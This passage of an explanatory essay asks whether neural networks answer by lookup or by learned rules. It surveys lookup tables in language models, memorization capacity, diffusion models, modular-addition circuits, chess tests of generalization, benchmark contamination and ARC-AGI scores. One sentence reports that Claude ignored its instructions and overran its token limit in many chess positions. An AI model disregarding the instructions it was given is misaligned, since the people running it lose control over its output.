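| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH: competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
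| HumanEval: writing short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The smaller table improved BIG-Bench Hard by 5.0 points but the two tests of plain factual recall by only 1.9 and 0.2, although a lookup table might be expected to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table identifies familiar phrases near the start of the network, which leaves more layers for everything else. An ordinary language model needs about six layers to recognize that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person and not a country. The paper's measurements support this explanation, since the fifth layer of the network with the table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the network without it.

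The network also seemed to have more capacity for distant parts of a text. In one test, a model had to retrieve several facts hidden in a long document. The model without a table scored 84.2, and the one with the smaller table scored 97.0, even when the researchers stopped its training early so that both models had the same loss beforehand.

Tables of this kind have since appeared in much larger models. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) describes the table in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has about 320 million rows and 51.2 billion parameters, compared with 125 billion in the rest of the network, and the model reads 16 rows for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's model of that name has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others. DeepSeek released it on 10 September and four days later began routing all requests for the older, larger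 V4-Pro to it (DeepSeek, 2026). Its strong results aren't evidence for the table in particular, because DeepSeek changed much of the design and the training data at the same time.

One reason for the interest is that a larger table adds almost no computing per token, as *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) points out. The tokens alone also determine which rows are needed, so the program can keep the table in a computer's cheaper main memory and fetch the rows ahead of time. When Cheng and colleagues did this with a table of 100 billion parameters, the models they tested slowed down by less than 3%.

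### What the table holds and what the network does

Language models improve smoothly, as scaling laws describe, even when only their lookup tables grow. Cheng and colleagues kept the network of a modern language model fixed and enlarged its table from about 258,000 slots to 10 million, and the loss fell as a power law.

But with a fixed number of parameters, enlarging the table helped only up to a point. The loss was lowest when the table took 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. At about 60%, the model was no better than one with no table, and larger shares made it worse. The tables in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash hold 29% and 26% of all parameters, which is not far from the best share in these smaller experiments.

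The useful entries are mostly short, fixed phrases. *Lngram* (2026), which tests a related design, finds that the benefit comes mainly from patterns of two or three tokens. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a table that used only single tokens didn't help, despite its extra parameters. In Engram, the gate tends to open at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". The table returns the same rows for a phrase wherever it occurs, so the network has to determine whether they are relevant. Removing the gate was one of the three most damaging changes that Cheng and colleagues made to the design.

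They also switched off the table in a trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, with TriviaQA falling the most. Scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text, stayed at 81% to 93%. The test is harsh because the network had never run without its table, and the researchers don't draw conclusions from it about mixed tasks such as reasoning. But the difference between facts and reading is too large to be a side effect of the method.

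The table therefore supplies facts and familiar phrases, and the network determines what the text requires. This fits the results for kNN-LM, where a store of examples was valuable mainly because a network had learned which passages were alike, and where no store could supply the count for a new set of instruments. It also suggests that Engram improved reasoning scores when kNN-LM didn't because Engram provides its information early enough for the network to use it in reasoning, while kNN-LM can only adjust the network's prediction at the end.

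The same experiment shows that a network doesn't need a separate table to store facts. The model with a table would score about 15 on TriviaQA if the table were switched off. The model that never had a table scored 48.8, so it must have stored many facts in its ordinary parameters.

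## Whether trained neural networks work by lookup

Language models store facts in their ordinary parameters, but what else they store there is less clear. Domingos's theorem doesn't help, because it applies both to networks that learned a general rule and to networks that didn't. Researchers have instead measured how much networks can store, compared their outputs with those of simple lookup rules, and analysed the internal workings of a few small networks.

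### How much the parameters can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models can store by training them on random text, where the only thing to learn is the text itself. Each training example had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Recording one token takes 11 bits, so recording one example takes 704 bits.

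After training, the model's own probabilities reveal how much it has stored. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, a compression program that uses the model needs only log₂(1/p) bits for that token. A model that has stored nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, which costs the full 11 bits. A model that has stored the token perfectly gives it a probability of 1, which costs nothing. For N examples, the total saving is

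memorized bits = 704N − Σ log₂(1/p)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the training set.

Morris and colleagues repeated this with larger and larger training sets. The models memorized small sets completely, but beyond a certain size the total amount they memorized stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 examples. Across models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the capacity was around 3.6 bits per parameter. Giving each parameter 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

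At that rate, Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. In Geng and colleagues' tests, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 9.70, which means that each token took about 3.3 bits to specify, even with the model's predictions. If the model used all its capacity to store exact text at 3.3 bits per token, it could hold about 9 billion tokens, or one in every 1,700 of its training tokens.

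A language model of this kind therefore can't be a store of its training text like the explicit one in kNN-LM. The number of bits a model can store per parameter is uncertain, but not by enough to change this conclusion. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts that appear 1,000 times each in training, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 for random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the usual range at 2 to 4. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity measurements was hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3 8B, but their estimate would have to be more than a thousand times too low for all the text to fit.

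The parameters can still store many facts. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. They can also store common phrases, frequencies of short word sequences, or one typical example from each cluster of similar ones. So the calculation rules out storing everything, but a model could still answer by comparing its input with a compressed store.

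### What happens when the room runs out

Morris and colleagues then switched to web text with duplicates removed. Ordinary text has patterns, so a model can predict some of a passage without having stored it. They therefore counted as memorized only the bits that a model saved in encoding its training passages beyond those saved by a reference model trained on much more text.

As the training set approached the model's capacity, the loss on new text rose. Once it exceeded that capacity, the loss fell quickly and the model memorized less of each passage. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and that the shared information is what generalizes.

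They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they completed it word for word. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage, while those trained on the largest sets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. An exact completion therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the passage. For example, a model that can add will correctly complete a sum from its training text whether or not it stored that sum.

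A model with a short description also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a bound of the form

R ≤ R̂ + Δ·√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here R is the expected error on new documents, R̂ the error on m training documents, C the length of the compressed model in bits, Δ the range of possible errors, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of short descriptions is limited, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large random sample of documents by luck. Suppose there are a million documents and the error is the share of tokens the model gets wrong. If the model compresses to 100,000 bits, its error on new documents is almost certainly no more than 19 percentage points above its training error. If it compresses to 10 million bits, the formula allows a gap of more than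 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

Ordinary language models take billions of bits to write down, so Lotfi and colleagues trained models that could be described in fewer bits. They started from random parameters and let training change them only along a limited number of directions. This guaranteed better predictions than random guessing for models with more than 800 million parameters, and the guarantees were better for larger models. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't simply better at repeating their training data, which seems right for these specially compressed models. But the guarantees cover only new documents from the training distribution, and a compact table of word frequencies could have one too.

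### Stored text and stored facts

Language models store some text word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that larger models tend to memorize more and that repetition is a main cause. When researchers removed repeated passages and retrained the models, attacks that try to recover training text became much less successful. Near-copies also lead to memorization, because a model can piece together a passage from several partly overlapping versions. This fits the capacity estimates, since a model that can store only a tiny fraction of its text gains most by storing what recurs.

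Researchers can also edit some facts in a network as if they were records. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues changed the parameters of one layer in a GPT-2 model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to other wordings of the question and left most unrelated facts unchanged. However, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to which layer to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't establish where the network stored the original fact.

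Simple counting reproduces many of a language model's predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built sets of rules from n-gram statistics of the training text. The rules' top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

These shares are high, but much of any text is easy to predict, so even two very different methods will agree on the end of a common phrase. The rules and the model would still disagree on about one token in five in the stories and one in three on Wikipedia, so most sentences would contain at least one disagreement. Nguyen's results make it plausible that short-range statistics account for much of what these models do, but they don't show that the models get their answers by counting.

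### New images from old patches

Lookup can also produce new outputs. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) show this for image-generating networks in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to training images. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Kamb and Ganguli first consider a model that learns this task perfectly. At each step, it compares the noisy image with every training image and moves toward a weighted average of them, with weights that fall with distance along a Gaussian curve. This is the kernel regression used earlier to estimate the price of the 2,000-square-foot house, with whole images in place of prices. As the noise shrinks, the Gaussian narrows until the nearest training image has almost all the weight. The process ends with an exact copy of that image, so a perfectly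 trained diffusion model could only reproduce its training images.

Convolutional networks can't learn the perfect rule because each pixel's update at any moment depends only on a window around it, and because the network applies the same small detectors at every position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best rule within both limits, and it is the same lookup applied to patches. Each window moves toward similar patches from anywhere in any training image, and distant windows can move toward patches from different images. At the end, every pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

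Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3 × 3 pixels. In a finished image, each pixel then only has to match the majority colour of its own window. Vertical stripes two pixels wide work because every window contains six pixels of the central pixel's colour and three of the other. In an image 32 pixels wide, each of the 16 pairs of columns can be black or white, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 images. All but two of them are new, and many other patterns also work.

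To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks. They took the window sizes from the trained networks but otherwise calculated the images directly from the training data. On four collections of small images, the formula accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in a typical output of the best-matching type of network. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the image can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

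A new image from these networks is therefore not evidence against lookup, because the image as a whole may be far from every training image even though each of its patches is close to a stored one.

The match was weaker for a network with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image affect one another. The patch formula accounted for about 77% of the variation in its typical output, compared with 48% for the formula that copies whole images. The network often produced a more coherent object than the patch formula's patchwork. Language models also depend on attention, so the convolutional result doesn't carry over to them directly.

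### The claim that language models are lookup tables

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, examines the philosophical version of the lookup claim. It holds that training writes input-output pairs into the parameters, and that the model retrieves its answers instead of working them out. Yetman finds hints of this view in the work of several critics of language models, including the description of a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". The phrase may describe only the model's task, which almost everyone agrees is to continue text according to how words combine, or it may describe how the model does the task, which is disputed.

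Yetman's alternative is that models use representations. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can use the information, and this use helps cause behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to find their way, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

One of Yetman's main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, it proposed a legal next move 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained it on games from which they had removed a quarter of the possible lines of play. It still proposed legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, including games that followed the missing lines, for which an exact lookup table would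 have had no entries.

This is good evidence against exact lookup but weaker evidence against a nearest-neighbour method, which also answers new inputs. Yetman considers a version of such a method, a "fuzzy hash table" that groups similar inputs. Such a table might translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" into French as *chaton* because it shares most of its letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups are learned representations of the input, so the fuzzy table still relies on representations.

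The reply defends Yetman's thesis but makes it compatible with much of what the critics say. If a fuzzy hash table counts as using representations, showing that a network uses representations doesn't show that it has learned a rule. Whether it has learned a rule depends on what the representations are and what the network does with them, which researchers can check for a few small networks.

### A network that adds by turning a dial

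In 2023, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does addition modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to get nearly all the others right. As in the recursive feature machine's task, changing one number in a sum always changes the answer, so the nearest stored sums don't help to predict it.

The network's method is easiest to picture as a dial with 113 marks. It places each number on the dial by turning a fixed number of marks for every unit. Take the sum 60 + 70, which is 130, or 17 after wrapping around, and a speed of 14 marks per unit:

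1. The number 60 turns the dial 60 × 14 = 840 marks. That is seven full turns and 49 marks, so 60 sits at mark 49.
2. The number 70 turns it 980 marks, so 70 sits at mark 76.
3. The network combines the two turns. Since 49 + 76 = 125, the dial ends at mark 12.
4. It compares this position with that of every possible answer. The number 17 turns the dial 17 × 14 = 238 marks, which is also mark 12.

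Inside the network, each position is an angle, described by its cosine and sine. The network combines two angles by multiplying and adding these numbers, as in the school formula

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Each possible answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between its position and the combined position. The score is 1 if the two coincide and −1 if they are opposite.

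One speed isn't enough. At 14 marks per unit, the wrong answer 25 sits at mark 11, right next to the correct position. The network therefore uses several speeds and adds up the scores. This is how three possible answers score with five speeds:

| Possible answer | Speed 14 | Speed 35 | Speed 41 | Speed 42 | Speed 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
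| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's internal signals. The network could no longer add when they removed the frequencies it relied on, but removing other frequencies did little harm.

The network looks up the position of each of the 113 numbers on the dial, but it computes all 12,769 sums with one rule instead of storing them. The rule can't handle a 114th number, because the network has no position for it, and the network was trained on only one artificial task. However, in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed modular addition into the training text of language models with up to 4 billion parameters and found the same kind of circular pattern in the models that learned to do the addition.

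### Which documents affect an answer

Researchers can't yet take apart a whole language model in this way, but they can estimate which training documents affected an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more or less in training. Retraining the model without each document in turn would measure this more directly, but it would take far too much computation.

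Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as what year a library opened, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or the value of x in an equation. The researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each answer, then searched the top 500 for the answer.

| Questions | Answer in the top 500 documents, 7-billion model | Answer in the top 500 documents, 35-billion model |
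|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

The researchers did find steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in a random part of the collection, but the documents containing them hadn't reached the top 500.

The documents that did rank highly often showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, a formula or piece of code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents. One would expect this if the models recalled facts individually but learned one procedure for many slope problems.

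Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents missing from their sample of 5 million, which was a small part of the training text. They think this is unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers, and the influence of documents about slopes supports their view. The method also involves several approximations and treats the attention layers as fixed. The researchers chose mathematical tasks that the models could already do reliably, so the results provide little evidence about harder reasoning, where the models might rely on similar problems they had seen.

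### How one network can do both

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, explain mathematically how one learner can hold both a rule and a list of exceptions. In their model, each input is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a hidden rule sets the label to the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. For the rest, called "facts", a coin toss sets the label. The learner isn't told which examples are facts, but has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the label of every fact.

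A purely linear learner can't both learn the hidden rule and fit the facts. If it learns the rule exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Adjusting its weights to fit the facts makes it get the rule wrong.

A kernel machine can do both if its measure of similarity has two parts. A simple example is

K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If each input has 10,000 numbers, ρ for two unrelated inputs is typically about 0.01 in size, so ρ² is only about 0.0001. For an input compared with itself, both are 1. The second part therefore works almost like an exact lookup table, and the machine can use it to correct its answer on one stored example while hardly affecting the others. The first part is small for any one pair of examples, but it adds up over thousands of them and captures the rule.

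The best balance depends on the share of facts, ε. For kernel regression trained to reduce squared error, Farné and colleagues' result amounts to

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This is about 0.94 when a tenth of the examples are facts and 5.3 when half are. With this balance, the machine recalls every fact and applies the rule as accurately as any kernel they studied can with this training method. With a smaller b, the machine has to give up some facts to reach that accuracy, and with a larger b it keeps the facts but learns the rule less well.

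Having facts in the data still makes the kernel machine learn the rule more slowly. With 100 times as many examples, its error on the rule falls to about a tenth, while the best possible method's falls to about a hundredth. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can match the best method's rate and also remember the facts.

They also tried a version with real photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. With fixed random features, the model failed to memorise many of the car labels at the settings that were best for telling cats from dogs. With features learned by a four-layer convolutional network, it memorised all of them at the best settings. Feature learning therefore reduced the conflict between rules and facts, though the task may have been easier than the theoretical one because cars look so unlike cats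 and dogs.

### What a larger network adds

If lookup and rules share the same parameters, a larger network could use its extra parameters for either. Huang and colleagues argue that it uses them for whatever the smaller network left out that most reduces the training loss. In their simplified model, each task consists of features, and a feature's value is the frequency of the task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones.

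Suppose one task makes up 92% of the data and another 8%, and that the first four features of each task contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Weighted by the tasks' shares of the data, the common task's features contribute 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature contributes 0.08. A network with room for three features uses them all for the common task, however much data it gets, and it needs room for a fourth before it begins to learn the rare task.

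The smaller network makes some progress whenever a rare example comes up, but the common examples that follow push the same parameters in other directions and undo it. A larger network soon has little error left to correct on the common tasks, so they change its parameters less, and what it learned from one rare example is still there when the next one arrives.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two made-up tasks. The tasks were modular addition and comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. The larger models learned tasks that were too rare for the smaller ones. The models learned less well when the same number of examples came in widely spaced bursts, which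 is consistent with forgetting between bursts.

The larger models stored more examples and also did better on pairs of tokens that the researchers had kept out of training. Only larger models that were trained on modular addition often enough learned to do new sums. Retaining examples for longer seems to have given them time to find the rule. Memorization can therefore be a step toward learning a general rule.

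This counts against treating a larger network as just a bigger store. But Huang and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar tokens, in tasks the models had practised. They also point out that showing a smaller model a task more often may be a more efficient way to teach the task than building a larger model. In their account, extra size lets a network learn rarer parts of its training distribution, which may include general rules as well as obscure facts. The account doesn't explain how a network would handle a kind of task absent from its training data.

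## Tests that separate stored answers from general learning

A direct way to test how a system handles unfamiliar cases is to keep the required rule the same, move the cases further and further from the training data, and see whether performance falls. An exact lookup table fails at the first new case, and a nearest-neighbour method gets worse as its closest stored cases become less relevant. A program that applies the right rule does equally well everywhere.

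That last prediction holds only if the unfamiliar cases are no harder than the familiar ones. Someone who has learned to multiply will make more mistakes with 7,846 × 9,327 than with 7 × 8, because the larger problem has more steps. When performance falls, the tester has to work out how much of the fall comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

### Familiar problems with something changed

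In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one assumption changed. One was addition in base 9, which follows the same procedure as in base 10 but has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 and 62 in base 9. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit sums in base 10 but much worse in base 9. The team found similar drops in other tasks, such as judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Scores usually stayed above chance, so some of what the models had learned did transfer.

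In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. In a second test, the team added an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. A system that copied the form of similar problems would make this mistake, because the numbers in a school problem nearly always matter.

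Developers replaced the models in both studies long ago. Current models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and the best do research-level calculations in physics. They are unlikely to fail just because a problem uses a different number base or new names.

### Chess positions that nobody plays

Companies rarely disclose what their models trained on, which makes it hard to say how unfamiliar a test question is. Chess gets around part of this problem. Records of past games show which positions people play and write about, and the rules are the same in every position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared language models on 500 positions of each of three kinds:

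- Familiar openings occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players.
- Random-move positions arise from the normal starting position after each side has made ten random legal moves. None of them is in the database, but the pawns and pieces still stand roughly where they might in an ordinary game.
- Scattered positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They satisfy the basic rules for a valid position, but most would hardly ever come up in a real game.

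Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The engine Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss well above 100 means it was a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum.

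The table shows the average loss and, for the Gemini and Claude models, the share of illegal moves in brackets. Both ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The GPT-5 losses are calculated from the averages and percentage reductions that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Model | Familiar openings | Random-move positions | Scattered positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
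| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 also made illegal moves in at least 70% of the scattered positions. Its legal moves in those positions were on average no better than moves picked at random.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. Weak moves in strange positions might just mean that the positions are difficult, but a bishop moves the same way wherever it stands, so a player who has learned the rules shouldn't break them when the board looks odd.

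This is good evidence that the models relied on familiarity when they had to answer at once, but weaker evidence that they had never learned the rules. A king surrounded by scattered pieces is probably in check more often than a king in a standard opening, and most moves are illegal when the king is in check. In one of the paper's examples, White is in check and GPT-5 overlooks it. To notice a check like that, the model has to reconstruct the board from a line of text and trace the path of every enemy piece, which is a lot to do without working through intermediate steps.

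The last row of the table supports this reading. With time to reason, the same model reduced its average loss in scattered positions from 846 to 299 and made fewer illegal moves, whereas more time would not help a player who didn't know how the pieces move.

Pleiss and colleagues interpret the row differently, suggesting that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on a typical scattered position and 3,400 on a familiar one, yet its loss fell by only 65% in scattered positions, compared with 77% in familiar ones. The ratio between the two losses grew from about 16 to about 25. These figures are correct, but the argument depends on measuring gains as percentages. In absolute terms, reasoning reduced the loss by about 547 points per move in scattered positions and 40 in familiar ones. It is hard to see what the model could have recalled in positions that resemble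 no known game. It still played poorly there, losing 299 points per move, about the value of a knight or bishop.

They also report that progress is slowing where there is little to recall. The loss in scattered positions fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But with moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss was about 67% lower than GPT-4o's.

The Claude figures also need a correction. The researchers limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and in 200 of the 500 scattered positions it ignored its instructions, started to reason in writing, and ran out of room. Most of those answers were scored as illegal moves. Without them, the illegal share is still 54.3%.

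No human players took the test, and the newest model in it dates from February 2026. With two seconds per move, the specialist chess network Leela Chess Zero's average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three kinds of position, so strong play was possible in all of them. It made no illegal moves, but that shows little about learning, because ordinary code gives a chess engine its list of legal moves.

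### Test questions in the training data

A test is contaminated when the training data includes its questions or close copies of them. It then measures performance on cases seen in training while appearing to measure performance on new ones.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from the MMLU exam. For 13.8% of them, the results contained both a good part of the wording and the right answer. A model could therefore have read these questions in training, but this doesn't show that it did, or that reading them raised its score. The paper estimates a gain of about four percentage points, but it gets this by multiplying the accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

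A second experiment tested whether rewording questions lowered accuracy. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions, and six older models answered the old and new versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with new wording, and to 54.5% in a version that described the key people and things instead of naming them. Two models lost nearly 15 points on that version, while GPT-4o lost none. Some of the loss may come from added difficulty, because a model must also work out who or what each description refers to. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject implies a starting accuracy of 66.0%, not 61.5%.

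Reddy and Karmakar found signs of memorization on 72.5% of questions. They hid one of the wrong answers and asked the model to restore it, and in a separate test they hid a word in the question. Capable language models can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence, so the 72.5% figure is probably much too high. The models restored a wrong answer word for word in 14.2% of cases. That is harder to do without having seen the question, although some wrong answers are easy to guess from the others.

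Researchers can also look for memorization by changing problems so slightly that a person would ignore the changes. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight code-writing models this way. They altered each problem in steps and recorded the largest drop in performance between one step and the next. StarCoder had drops of up to 0.8 on the APPS problems, which its developers had included in its training data. But two public collections that many researchers suspected of contamination showed little sign of it, which suggests that a public test can still be useful. The drops were between 0.2 and 0.4 for Defects4J and below 0.1 for CVEFixes, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other tests of program repair.

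Passing such a test is good evidence against exact lookup, but not against a nearest-neighbour method. After a very small change to a problem, the closest stored case is usually the same, so the method gives the same answer. Djiré and colleagues point out that a large drop in performance can mean either that the model memorized the original problem or that it never understood problems of that kind.

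### Puzzles with a new rule each time

A tester who writes new problems and keeps them secret doesn't need to know what a model trained on. Chollet did this in 2019 with the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by colouring the largest shape blue. The solver then has to apply the rule to another grid and get every cell correct.

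Each task has its own rule, so the stored answers to other tasks are little help. Two tasks might use almost identical grids, but the solver must colour the largest shape in one and the smallest in the other. A nearest-neighbour program that compared the grids would copy the wrong answer, much as it does with parity. The rules involve only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so knowing many facts gives no advantage.

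The first version was vulnerable to another shortcut. In a public contest in 2020, the winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks by brute-force search. Its author had written a set of grid operations, such as cropping and rotating, and the program tried combinations of them until one reproduced all the examples. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three, which a computer can search quickly, and ten billion sequences of five. Together, the contest's entries solved nearly half of the tasks.

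Search still works on some harder puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a 2026 program with no neural network that looks for short programs to explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task. As with Deep Blue, much of the credit belongs to the designers, who supplied the core-knowledge detectors that guide its search.

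Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using an enormous amount of computing. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contests, associates that jump with the arrival of reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering. It says the main development of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a program proposes, checks and revises a solution.

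Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose later and just as steeply. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the hidden tasks at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the winning system had no internet connection. Because the tasks were also secret, it couldn't have looked up the answers.

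Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Alibaba language model with a large built-in lookup table. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs to transform the grids, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single one.

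These scores show that the systems can find rules for tasks they have never seen, but it is less clear how new those rules are. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, observes that every concept needed for that version's test puzzles also appears in its training puzzles, so the test mostly requires combining familiar concepts in new ways. Contestants can also generate huge numbers of practice puzzles. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, part of the credit then goes to the people who anticipated what the hidden tasks would be like.

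### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. As *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and even the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the player takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time. To score 100%, a system must finish every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

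ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden so that nobody can memorize them. At first, language models could hardly play them at all.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
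| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

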